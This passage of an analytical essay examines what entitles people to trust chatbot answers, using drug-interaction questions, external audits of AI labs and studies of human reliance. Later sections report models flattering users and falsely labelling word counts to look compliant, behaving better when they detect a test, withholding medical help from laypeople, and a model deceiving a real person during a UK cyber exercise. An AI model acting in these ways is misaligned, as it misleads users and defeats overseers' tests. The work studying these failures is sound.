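| Full version | Anthropic has refused to give it to a UK parliamentary committee | Goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

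Neither arrangement measures how often a chatbot gives patients wrong answers about their medicines. METR's first large report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Transluce's work on deception comes closer, but it concerns something more like honesty than truthfulness, and a model that never deceives anyone can still be wrong about a drug such as clarithromycin.

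The audits can test what companies say about their models. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how METR compared this with a less confidently worded private version of the same report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. A similar comparison could be very useful to patients if a developer advertised its chatbot's accuracy on medical questions while keeping less flattering results private.

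Some of the work also bears indirectly on the truth of answers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six staff will look for attempts by OpenAI's models to subvert the mechanisms meant to align and control them. Test scores are of little use if a model behaves differently when tested, so evidence about this kind of behaviour affects how far anyone can rely on them.

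Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders can't judge the gravest risks by testing only the finished model, because some of those risks arise inside the company long before release. This argument applies less to drug questions. Patients use the finished model, so testers mostly need only that, and a hospital pharmacy can question it without anyone's permission. Measuring a chatbot's accuracy in public would take much less access than METR has, but it would require money, pharmacists and a developer that announces when it changes the model.

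### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

In the September proposal that led to METR's access, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, and that the two organisations are too close. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

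METR's conduct so far partly answers the worry that an evaluator will only repeat what its host company says, because METR has contradicted Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research, though it accepted free use of the company's models.

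But a reader can't tell how much METR would have disagreed with better access or fewer friends at the company, and the redactions make it harder to find out. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. When a House of Commons committee asked about this, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to supply the full report or the missing material, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Much like the patient, Members of Parliament have a conclusion from a source that seems competent, but they can't examine the evidence for it.

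Changing who controls evaluators' access would help more than finding evaluators with no personal ties to the industry. Bank supervisors can be firm because the law gives them access to banks. Evaluators with a similar legal right could be blunter. A public body could also read the redacted evidence on everyone else's behalf.

Institutions could also avoid relying on any single auditor. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues propose that many auditors, some human and some AI, each stake money on their verdicts about pieces of an AI system's reasoning and lose it if they cheat. They prove that, under their assumptions, the verdicts stay correct even if 30% of participants are malicious. In their experiments, the auditing system was 72.4% accurate, better than the alternatives they tried but far too low for certifying medical advice. Stakes also don't prevent honest errors that auditors share,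 which are likely to be common among AI auditors.

### Certificates and official truth

A certificate can also do harm by replacing judgment. In her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, O'Neill complained that the audits and targets then spreading through British public services often measured whatever was easy to measure and distracted professionals from their real work. Developers under pressure to pass a certification test might similarly train their models on questions like the ones in the test. Patients might stop asking questions once they saw the certificate, or assume that a certificate for drug interactions also covers advice about depression.

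These are good reasons to write certificates carefully. A useful one would state what the certifier tested, when, and on which version of the model, and it would expire. But a certificate may not take much judgment away from the patient, who couldn't judge the answer anyway and might otherwise go by how professional the app looks. The loss is greater for a physician, who could have spotted some of the errors.

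A deeper worry is that certifiers and adjudicators need to know the truth themselves. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that people who build AI systems to identify misinformation face a vicious circle. To know that a flagged claim is misinformation, they must know that the system is reliable, but to know that, they must know that the claims it flags are misinformation. The paper adds that deferring to expert consensus doesn't solve this, because experts agree most firmly on the easiest questions, and on the others it can be hard to tell which consensus to follow. It favors a system in which many human intermediaries pass on expert knowledge and contest one another's claims, with AI as just one more participant.

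The circularity arises only when nobody has independent access to the facts, as the paper acknowledges. Pharmacologists can give volunteers both clarithromycin and amlodipine and measure their blood pressure, so an adjudicator ruling on a claim about these drugs has evidence that doesn't come from the chatbot or its certifier. An adjudicator would have much less independent evidence about the merits of a vaccine mandate, so the argument for leaving that question to open dispute is stronger.

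Evans and colleagues share some of this worry. They warn that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truth and use them for censorship or propaganda, and that even honest adjudicators could entrench a mistaken view. They would therefore target only egregious untruths, let AI systems put forward unconventional theories, and keep adjudicators from relying heavily on precedent. These precautions would help keep honest adjudicators from entrenching mistakes, but they are rather weak against capture, since a government that appoints the adjudicators can also decide what counts as egregious.

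### What provenance can establish

A simpler limitation of provenance records is that they don't show whether a statement is correct. A signature on a drug leaflet shows who issued it, but if the manufacturer got a drug interaction wrong, the leaflet will give the wrong advice even if every signature is valid. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanisms reveal who generated a piece of content but don't guarantee that the source is trustworthy.

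Origin can still be good evidence. Someone who knows which database an answer came from can check how accurate that database has been. Provenance can also show whether agreement between sources is additional evidence. If two chatbots both call a combination safe and their provenance records lead back to the same web page, the second answer adds no evidence to the first, just as Goldman's thousand followers add no evidence to what their guru says.

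All of this requires wide adoption. C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of how content was made, is gaining support, but Marchal and colleagues describe it as far from ubiquitous. Until most genuine content carries such a record, people can point to a missing one to discredit a genuine document.

### Grounds for a particular answer

Good systems and good governance might still leave a patient with no adequate reason to rely on the answer on the screen. This is the objection of Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, who name the framework of Marchal and colleagues among those that leave this gap. A system may be accurate on average and have excellent auditors while the user can't tell whether this answer is one of the good ones. They hold that reliance on a particular output is warranted only if, besides being accurate enough, the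 system meets three conditions:

- Epistemic humility. The system communicates the limits of its competence in a way the user can act on, and continues to do so when the user questions the answer or asks for confirmation.
- Epistemic access. The user can, in practice, see what evidence supports the answer, find out why the system selected that evidence, and challenge the result.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice. The system gives people's knowledge and needs due weight, and does not discount them because of a name, a way of speaking or the lack of a professional title.

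Each condition has a threshold that depends on the context, and exceeding one threshold can't make up for missing another. Karnatak and colleagues therefore oppose combining the three conditions into a single trust score. A system that displays its sources clearly but dismisses some patients' reports of their own symptoms could get a high average score and still fail those patients.

One case is IatroBench, a set of 60 clinical scenarios that researchers put to six leading models, ten times each. It measured two kinds of harm: giving dangerous advice and withholding necessary help. For 22 of the scenarios, the researchers kept the clinical facts the same and changed only who was asking. The five models tested this way gave more complete guidance to a physician than to a layperson. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with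 the same problem received a generic suggestion to see a professional. Many of the scenarios described people who had already tried seeing a professional or couldn't see one.

Karnatak and colleagues find possible failures of all three conditions. The patient's need counted for less than the physician's. The reply did not disclose that the model was withholding anything or explain how to object. The patient also couldn't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or was refusing to share it. There can be good reasons to treat patients and physicians differently, since a psychiatrist can monitor someone whose dose is falling, but Karnatak and colleagues want the system to state and justify any such difference. They acknowledge that the benchmark can't show how real products explain their refusals or handle complaints.

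The case also raises a problem for the proposal in *Truthful AI*. A suggestion to see a professional contains no falsehood, so a chatbot could comply with a rule against negligent falsehood by refusing every difficult question. Cheap certification would not catch this problem either. When an AI model judged the IatroBench responses, it found no harm from withheld help in 73% of those a physician had rated harmful. Its agreement with the physician was 0.045 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

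Epistemic access is, however, a demanding requirement to place on every user. Someone without training in pharmacology can open the cited study and still not know whether it supports the answer. If warrant required being able to judge this, patients would rarely be warranted in believing a pharmacist either, the conclusion Hardwig's argument was meant to avoid. When companies can't disclose how a system works, Karnatak and colleagues accept other audit mechanisms, ways to contest an answer, or summaries of the evidence instead. The same allowance seems right when the obstacle is the user's lack of training, but it means relying on auditors again.

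How users interpret a system's refusals also depends on the system's quality. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, an assistant for policy research that declines to answer when its documents don't support a claim. When its collection held about 50 reports, it declined 40% to 70% of the time, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

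An institution could supply some of what Karnatak and colleagues ask for by attaching its findings to individual answers. The chatbot might display, next to its reply about the antibiotic, the number of questions about that class of drug that pharmacists had put to the current version, the number of dangerous drug pairs it had missed, and a link to a pharmacist. The patient would then have a reason to believe this particular answer, and could ask the pharmacist if that reason seemed too weak.

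## How well people judge which AI statements to believe

All four positions require people to use some judgment. Someone who checks statements has to choose which ones to check, and someone who relies on signs of reliability has to tell good signs from worthless ones. A patient who sees test results next to a chatbot's answer still has to decide whether the results are good enough to justify believing it. Researchers have studied how well people make these judgments mostly by giving them AI advice that is sometimes wrong and observing how they use it.

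### Measuring appropriate reliance

What people say about how much they rely on an AI system is a poor guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the system's advice. Counting how often people agree with the advice is better, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this measure doesn't separate people who relied on the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway.

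Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get round this by having people answer each question twice, once before they see the advice and once after. They leave out the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell what the person was relying on. They then calculate two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to the correct answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
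- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a pharmacy student answers yes-or-no questions about drug interactions, then sees a chatbot's answers and can change her own. They disagree on 40 questions, and each is right on 20. At first she switches to the chatbot's answer on half of the questions it got right and keeps her own on half of those it got wrong. Both rates are 50%, and she ends up with 20 correct answers. Then she takes a course on how chatbots go wrong. On the next 40 disagreements, again split evenly, she switches 16 times when the chatbot is right and four times when it is wrong. She has still followed the chatbot on 20 of 40 questions, so her overall trust looks the same, but both rates are now 80% and she has 32 correct answers.

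She could also have switched to the chatbot's answer more often, on 15 of the 20 questions it got right and 15 of the 20 it got wrong. The first rate would rise to 75%, the second would fall to 25%, and she would still have 20 correct answers. If the chatbot had been right on 30 of the 40 questions, the same change would have raised her expected score from 20 to 25, even though she was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

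Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI judged half of them correctly. People who saw only the AI's verdict switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and kept a correct answer 71.9% of the time. For a second group, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it. This group switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and kept a correct answer 69.5% of the time, which was not significantly different. The two groups reported nearly the same trust in the AI, 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7. The highlighting seems to have made people somewhat better at using the advice without making them feel more trusting, although their final accuracy was only 56.3%.

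*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that little research has tested whether they are valid across fields. The two rates also require a person to have an answer before seeing the AI's. A patient who asks a chatbot about an antibiotic usually doesn't have one, so their alternative to believing the chatbot is to admit that they don't know.

### Saying "I don't know"

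Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied what AI advice does to that alternative. In five experiments, a total of 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some of them could also get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time because people rarely write about such details online. (Stronger models got most of the questions right. The experimenters wanted bad advice, so that nobody could explain people's use of it as sensible delegation to a reliable tool.)

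In experiment 1a, participants asked the live model questions. The later experiments used answers the model had given earlier, and in experiment 4 these appeared automatically. In experiments 2 to 4, half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | People | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
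|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 812 in all | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 843 in all | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 853 in all | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

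When no money was at stake in experiment 4, people without AI answered about 38% of the questions wrong, and people with AI about 92%. Of that 54-point increase, 34 points correspond to a drop in "I don't know" answers and 20 to a drop in correct answers. The AI must therefore have led some people to give wrong answers to questions whose answers they knew or could have worked out.

People with AI were also more confident. Experiment 2 asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, the average was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. When money was at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

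Money helped a little. People asked for advice less often (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in experiment 2), and those with AI got more answers right. In experiment 4, people with AI couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so they must have overruled it more often. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment rather than their ability to. They had predicted that money would do less to make people say "I don't know" when they had AI, but in experiments 3 and 4 it raised their readiness to say so by about the same amount with AI as without. People with AI still said "I don't know" far less often than people without it.

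These experiments can't show what happens when the advice is usually right, as Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge. If the model had been right about 90% of the questions, the same readiness to follow it would have produced far more correct answers than people managed alone. The experiments also don't show that it was unreasonable to stop saying "I don't know". A right answer won 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Someone who thought the AI was right 60% of the time should therefore have answered every question. Their mistake would have been misjudging how reliable the AI was on film details, which they had no easy way to check.

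### Friendly chatbots and the decision to check

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) found that people rated an AI health assistant's false answers as more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new assistant. Each chose a question from a list and got a false answer. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar think the conversational style increased credibility because it made people less likely to see the assistant as a mere machine that can't make subjective judgments.

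The experiment also compared four groups of people, who had different help with checking. One group had none, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. The third group could click a button to check the answer against evidence, and the fourth had to click it before going on. The warning icon did not reduce trust. Clicking the button did, but only about half of the people used it when it was optional. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the group that had to check provides better evidence of what checking does. But every answer was false, so the results don't show whether checking would also reduce trust in true ones.

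In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on three of them. Participants could click a button to open a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. For roughly half of them, the chatbot gave the same answers in a warmer style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" These participants agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often than those with the neutral version.

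Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots in general, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked everything and others checked nothing. This is a problem for the view that people should check AI statements one by one, because those who trust a chatbot most will be the least likely to catch its mistakes.

More surprisingly, people who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, but people who visited more ordinary web pages were not. The study's design may partly explain this. The researchers chose as each wrong answer the most common misleading one in the search results, so a search could easily have turned up the same mistake. People also chose where to look, and those who consulted a second AI system may have differed in other ways.

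People who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong. But teaching can make people more suspicious without improving their judgment. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin and Pantazi showed people videos about how AI can produce political disinformation. Afterwards, people classified more online news as false but were no better at telling true news from false.

### Explanations, sources and confidence

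Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether those reasons help people spot mistakes, using 308 participants and factual questions that most people get wrong. They made half of the AI's answers wrong, and varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

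| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with the former and lowering it with the latter. Adding an explanation to the sources eliminated most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

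Participants opened a source for only 22% to 28% of the answers that included sources. Some wrote that they changed their answer when the sources contradicted the AI. Others wrote that just seeing links made an answer more credible, which would mislead them if the links were irrelevant. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that people were less likely to verify an AI search result when it cited highly credible sources, and that reminders to verify did not make them more likely to do so. Not checking an answer because it cites a good source may be sensible, as long as the source supports the answer.

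Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent than when they were consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A patient could notice a contradiction without knowing any pharmacology. But three examples are very few, and contradictions will reveal fewer mistakes as chatbots get better at writing consistent explanations.

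Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, concludes that an explanation helps people tell correct AI statements from incorrect ones only if it contains something they can check, and otherwise just persuades them. This fits the results on sources and contradictions. The evidence on examples is mixed. Lumbroso cites a 2023 study in which explanations that used examples improved people's decisions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), examples made people more likely than highlighted features did to switch to correct advice, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. Whether an example gives readers something they can check probably depends on the reader and the task.

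An AI system can also display how confident it is. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) says that even a simple confidence indicator may help people adjust their reliance, and *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on housing estimates in which a confidence score did. The evidence on chatbots is more mixed, and Kim and colleagues report that only some ways of expressing uncertainty help. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which people answered medical questions and could look things up wherever they liked. Those with an AI system checked less and did worse than those without one. A confidence display can help a patient only if it is accurate and the patient acts on it, for example by asking a pharmacist when the system is only 60% sure.

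### Deciding first

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, psychologists' term for any design that makes people think before they accept advice. Such designs reduce overreliance but take more effort, according to the review of earlier work in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). *First Impressions* cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate.

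The risk is that people will then cling to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues had everyone answer before seeing the AI's advice, and the people who saw only the AI's verdict rejected about 70% of the correct advice that contradicted them. In the film experiments, people could see the advice before answering, and hardly anyone held back from following it. The tasks differed too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of deciding first, but it fits older research on human advisers. In that research, which Marcoccia and colleagues summarise, people who already had an opinion typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's.

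Deciding before seeing the AI's answer makes most sense for people who know something about the question. By writing down a diagnosis first, a physician can protect an informed judgment from the AI's influence. But if a patient has to guess whether two medicines are safe together and then becomes attached to the guess, they are worse off than if they had no opinion.

### Advice that is usually right

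Following an AI system more often can also improve people's results. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI system had judged each car from its photographs and technical details, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75% of the time. People who saw only its overall verdict were right 61.8% of the time. Those who also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details, with an explanation of each, were right 66.9% of the time.

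They had not become better at spotting mistakes. They followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%) but overruled wrong advice less often (35.4% instead of 43.8%). Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, following it more produced more correct answers. Accepting all of its advice would have made them right 75% of the time. Across the experiment, people overruled correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overruling the AI did more harm than good.

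Showing people the AI's separate verdicts increased their reliance on it when the verdicts agreed and made no difference when they conflicted. Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed than when they differed, but participants couldn't tell. Their response was reasonable, because outside the laboratory, agreement between two kinds of evidence is often a sign that a conclusion is right.

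People in these studies often fail to use good advice. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Another analysis they cite found that AI help improved people's performance, but that explanations didn't improve it further.

Expertise doesn't prevent overreliance on AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong verdict without reasons, the study's two groups were wrong 66% and 76% of the time. Participants who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions. Written reasons increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant words had no noticeable effect.

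Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians accepted an AI system's findings about images more readily than its overall conclusion, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves. That is a sensible way to use expert knowledge. In another study of medical imaging, however, more detailed AI output mostly helped people with less experience. Experts also don't always improve on a system's output when they depart from it. Lumbroso describes research on felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion differently by race for defendants with identical risk scores.

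### Where the burden should fall

People's ability to tell correct AI statements from incorrect ones improved most clearly when they had something to check, such as a source or a contradiction. Better checking tools could therefore help, but getting people to use them is difficult. People did not open most of the sources, about half of those offered a verification button ignored it, and reminders had no effect. Compulsory checks would reach the people who trust chatbots most, but would slow down everyone who had received a correct answer.

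Defenders of signs of reliability can reply that laypeople should not be trying to judge each answer. Schemmer and colleagues note that when people cannot spot an AI system's errors, they do best by always following a system that is more accurate than they are and never following one that is less accurate. The patient can spot few, if any, of the system's errors, and so most needs a reliable accuracy figure for questions about drug interactions. Such a figure would have helped the people judging car prices to accept more of the advice they got, and the people answering film questions to ignore theirs.

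*First Impressions* cites an experiment in which an AI model's stated accuracy affected how much laypeople trusted it, which is some evidence that people would use such figures. But warmth and fluent explanations also affect how much people believe, and developers control both. Users would see any genuine sign of reliability alongside these, which could weaken its effect.

Users' poor judgment is a good reason to give institutions part of the job. A user can't easily notice that friendliness is making false answers more believable, but a certifier could measure this effect before a chatbot's release by repeating Liao and Sundar's experiment with it. However, none of these experiments tested an institution, and users judging badly doesn't show that certifiers would judge well. Users would also still have to do some judging, because a reliable chatbot is of little use to people who overrule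 it when it is right. Karnatak and colleagues' demand that users be able to see the grounds for a particular answer is therefore reasonable, although the experiments suggest that a source people can open helps more than further explanation.

To measure how much people would benefit from better signs of reliability, researchers could repeat the film experiment with the AI's accuracy displayed beside each answer. If people who saw that the AI was nearly always wrong about such details went back to saying "I don't know", the original problem was a lack of information about the source. If they still followed its answers, a published test record would not be enough to protect the patient, and someone would have to keep unreliable answers off the screen.

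## Whether a good record covers statements nobody can check

An accuracy figure tells a patient how well a chatbot does on questions that pharmacists can mark. People also ask chatbots questions that nobody can mark yet, such as whether it is safe to combine two drugs that no study has tested together. Someone who believes the answers to those questions because the chatbot did well on the others is making an inference:

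1. The source was right about nearly all the statements that people checked.
2. The unchecked statements resemble the checked ones in whatever makes the source right or wrong.
3. The source does not behave differently when it expects no check.
4. The source is therefore right about nearly all the unchecked statements too.

A test record establishes only the first premise. How hard it is to support the other two depends on why a statement is unchecked. Pharmacists could check the answers to most patients' questions, but nobody has the time. Testers can still make their test questions resemble the unchecked ones by drawing them at random from those patients send in. They can't do this for questions with no known answer, because they couldn't mark the replies. The 3/*n* rule has the same limit, since it bounds the error rate only for the kind of question the testers drew.

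### Two chatbots with the same record

Suppose pharmacologists have studied four of eight pairs of medicines and found that two of those pairs interact dangerously. Nobody has studied the other four pairs, all of which also interact dangerously.

One chatbot is honest. It looks up each pair of drugs in a database and calls the pair safe unless it finds a warning. A second chatbot could work out the right answer for all eight pairs from the drugs' chemistry, but it gives that answer only when it expects someone to check. Otherwise it tells patients their tablets are safe, because that is what they hope to hear.

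| Pairs | Truth | Honest chatbot | Pleasing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two studied pairs, tested | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Two studied pairs, tested | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Four unstudied pairs, untested | Dangerous | Safe | Safe |

Both chatbots answer correctly about all four tested pairs and wrongly about the other four. Now suppose pharmacologists study a fifth pair, find that the drugs interact, and ask both chatbots about it before publishing. The honest one calls the pair safe, so the testers learn that its answers about unstudied drugs are unreliable. The pleasing one detects the test and answers correctly. The testers could go through all eight pairs and record eight correct answers from it, while it kept telling patients that the same drugs were safe.

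David Hume described a human version of this problem in 1751. His "sensible knave" is usually honest, because a good reputation benefits him, and cheats only when nobody is likely to find out. Until he first cheats, his record is the same as an honest person's. In 2024 a maintainer of xz, a widely used compression program, hid a back door in it after more than two years of useful contributions.

Trust in either chatbot's answers about unstudied pairs would also fail Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust. Those answers could get worse without anyone noticing, so people's trust in them would not change.

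### Reaching the limits of competence

The honest chatbot's failure is easier to deal with. Testers can look for the point where it starts making mistakes by asking about drugs that are newer, rarer or less like the ones it has handled before. They can also simulate unknown interactions by deleting the warnings for fifty known ones from the database. If the chatbot still identifies most of them, it must have some other way of working them out. To test a language model this way, they would need interactions discovered after its training, since it may have read about the older ones.

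Knowing how a system gets its answers also helps. A program that predicts drug interactions from the enzymes that break down each drug has some chance of being right about a new pair, but one that only looks for warnings has none.

An honest source can also say that it doesn't know. A pharmacist can check the statement "Nobody has studied these two drugs together", and it is more useful to the patient than a guess. But training may discourage such replies. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty.

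### Answers that please

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. This training rewards correct answers when raters can tell which answer is correct, and agreeable answers when they can't. The same training that makes a chatbot accurate on checkable questions may therefore lead it to tell people what they want to hear on the others.

OpenAI found that models can become too agreeable and flatter users, which AI researchers call sycophancy, when training gives people's preferences too much weight. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model flattered users so much. OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it but had no test that tracked flattery.

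Models can also learn to write answers that score well with an automated grader. OpenAI asked a version of GPT-5 Thinking for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then put a number in brackets after each sentence as if it had counted. It labelled the first sentence 12, but that sentence has 11 words. Anyone could count the words, but few readers would, because the labels make counting seem unnecessary.

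These examples show that flattery and false assurance occur, but not how often either one distorts answers that nobody can check. That frequency is hard to measure because a researcher has to know the right answer to see how far a model's answer departs from it.

### Telling a test from real use

A chatbot can behave better in tests than in real use only if something signals that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the difference, using 413 conversations from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers asked each model which kind a conversation was, using up to five questions that worked best for that model. Given one random conversation of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 would do so 89% of the time. The newest model tested from each of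 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

One question was whether a subtly wrong answer would likely harm anyone in the real world. A model that can answer this has the information it would need to treat patients differently from testers.

But Li and colleagues measured an ability, which a model may have without using. They had to ask each model directly, and the question might prompt a suspicion the model would not otherwise have had. A model could also hide the ability by answering wrongly. The conversations came from public sources and may not be typical of what any company's users write.

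Some models bring up being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge a model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend, because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator thought the results would be unreliable.

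The most direct evidence that this recognition changes behaviour comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The experiment's task offered a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating, which Claude Fable 5.2 took in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a statement that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same statement made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

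If those figures held generally, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test would understate its cheating almost fivefold. But the figures come from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Real tests are also seldom so easy to recognise.

### The UK test of July 2026

A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse, because it expects no real consequences. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the developers' safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to deceive a person unconnected to the test. AISI found no resulting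 harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. That could have been an honest mistake, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model in simulated copies of the exercise. They found that it gave invalid justifications for its conclusion. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

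Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. The mismatch is worrying for someone who relies on a chatbot's account of itself, because the model could give the right answer to a question about its conduct and then act otherwise.

Newer Claude models behaved better. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor. But UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that newer models also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic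 disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

The percentage of runs in which a model does harm can't show whether its conduct has improved or it is just recognising tests. Suppose a model does harm in 80% of the runs it takes to be real and in none of the runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises five runs in eight, it will do harm in 80% of the rest, which is 30% of all runs. A model whose conduct had really improved could produce the same figure.

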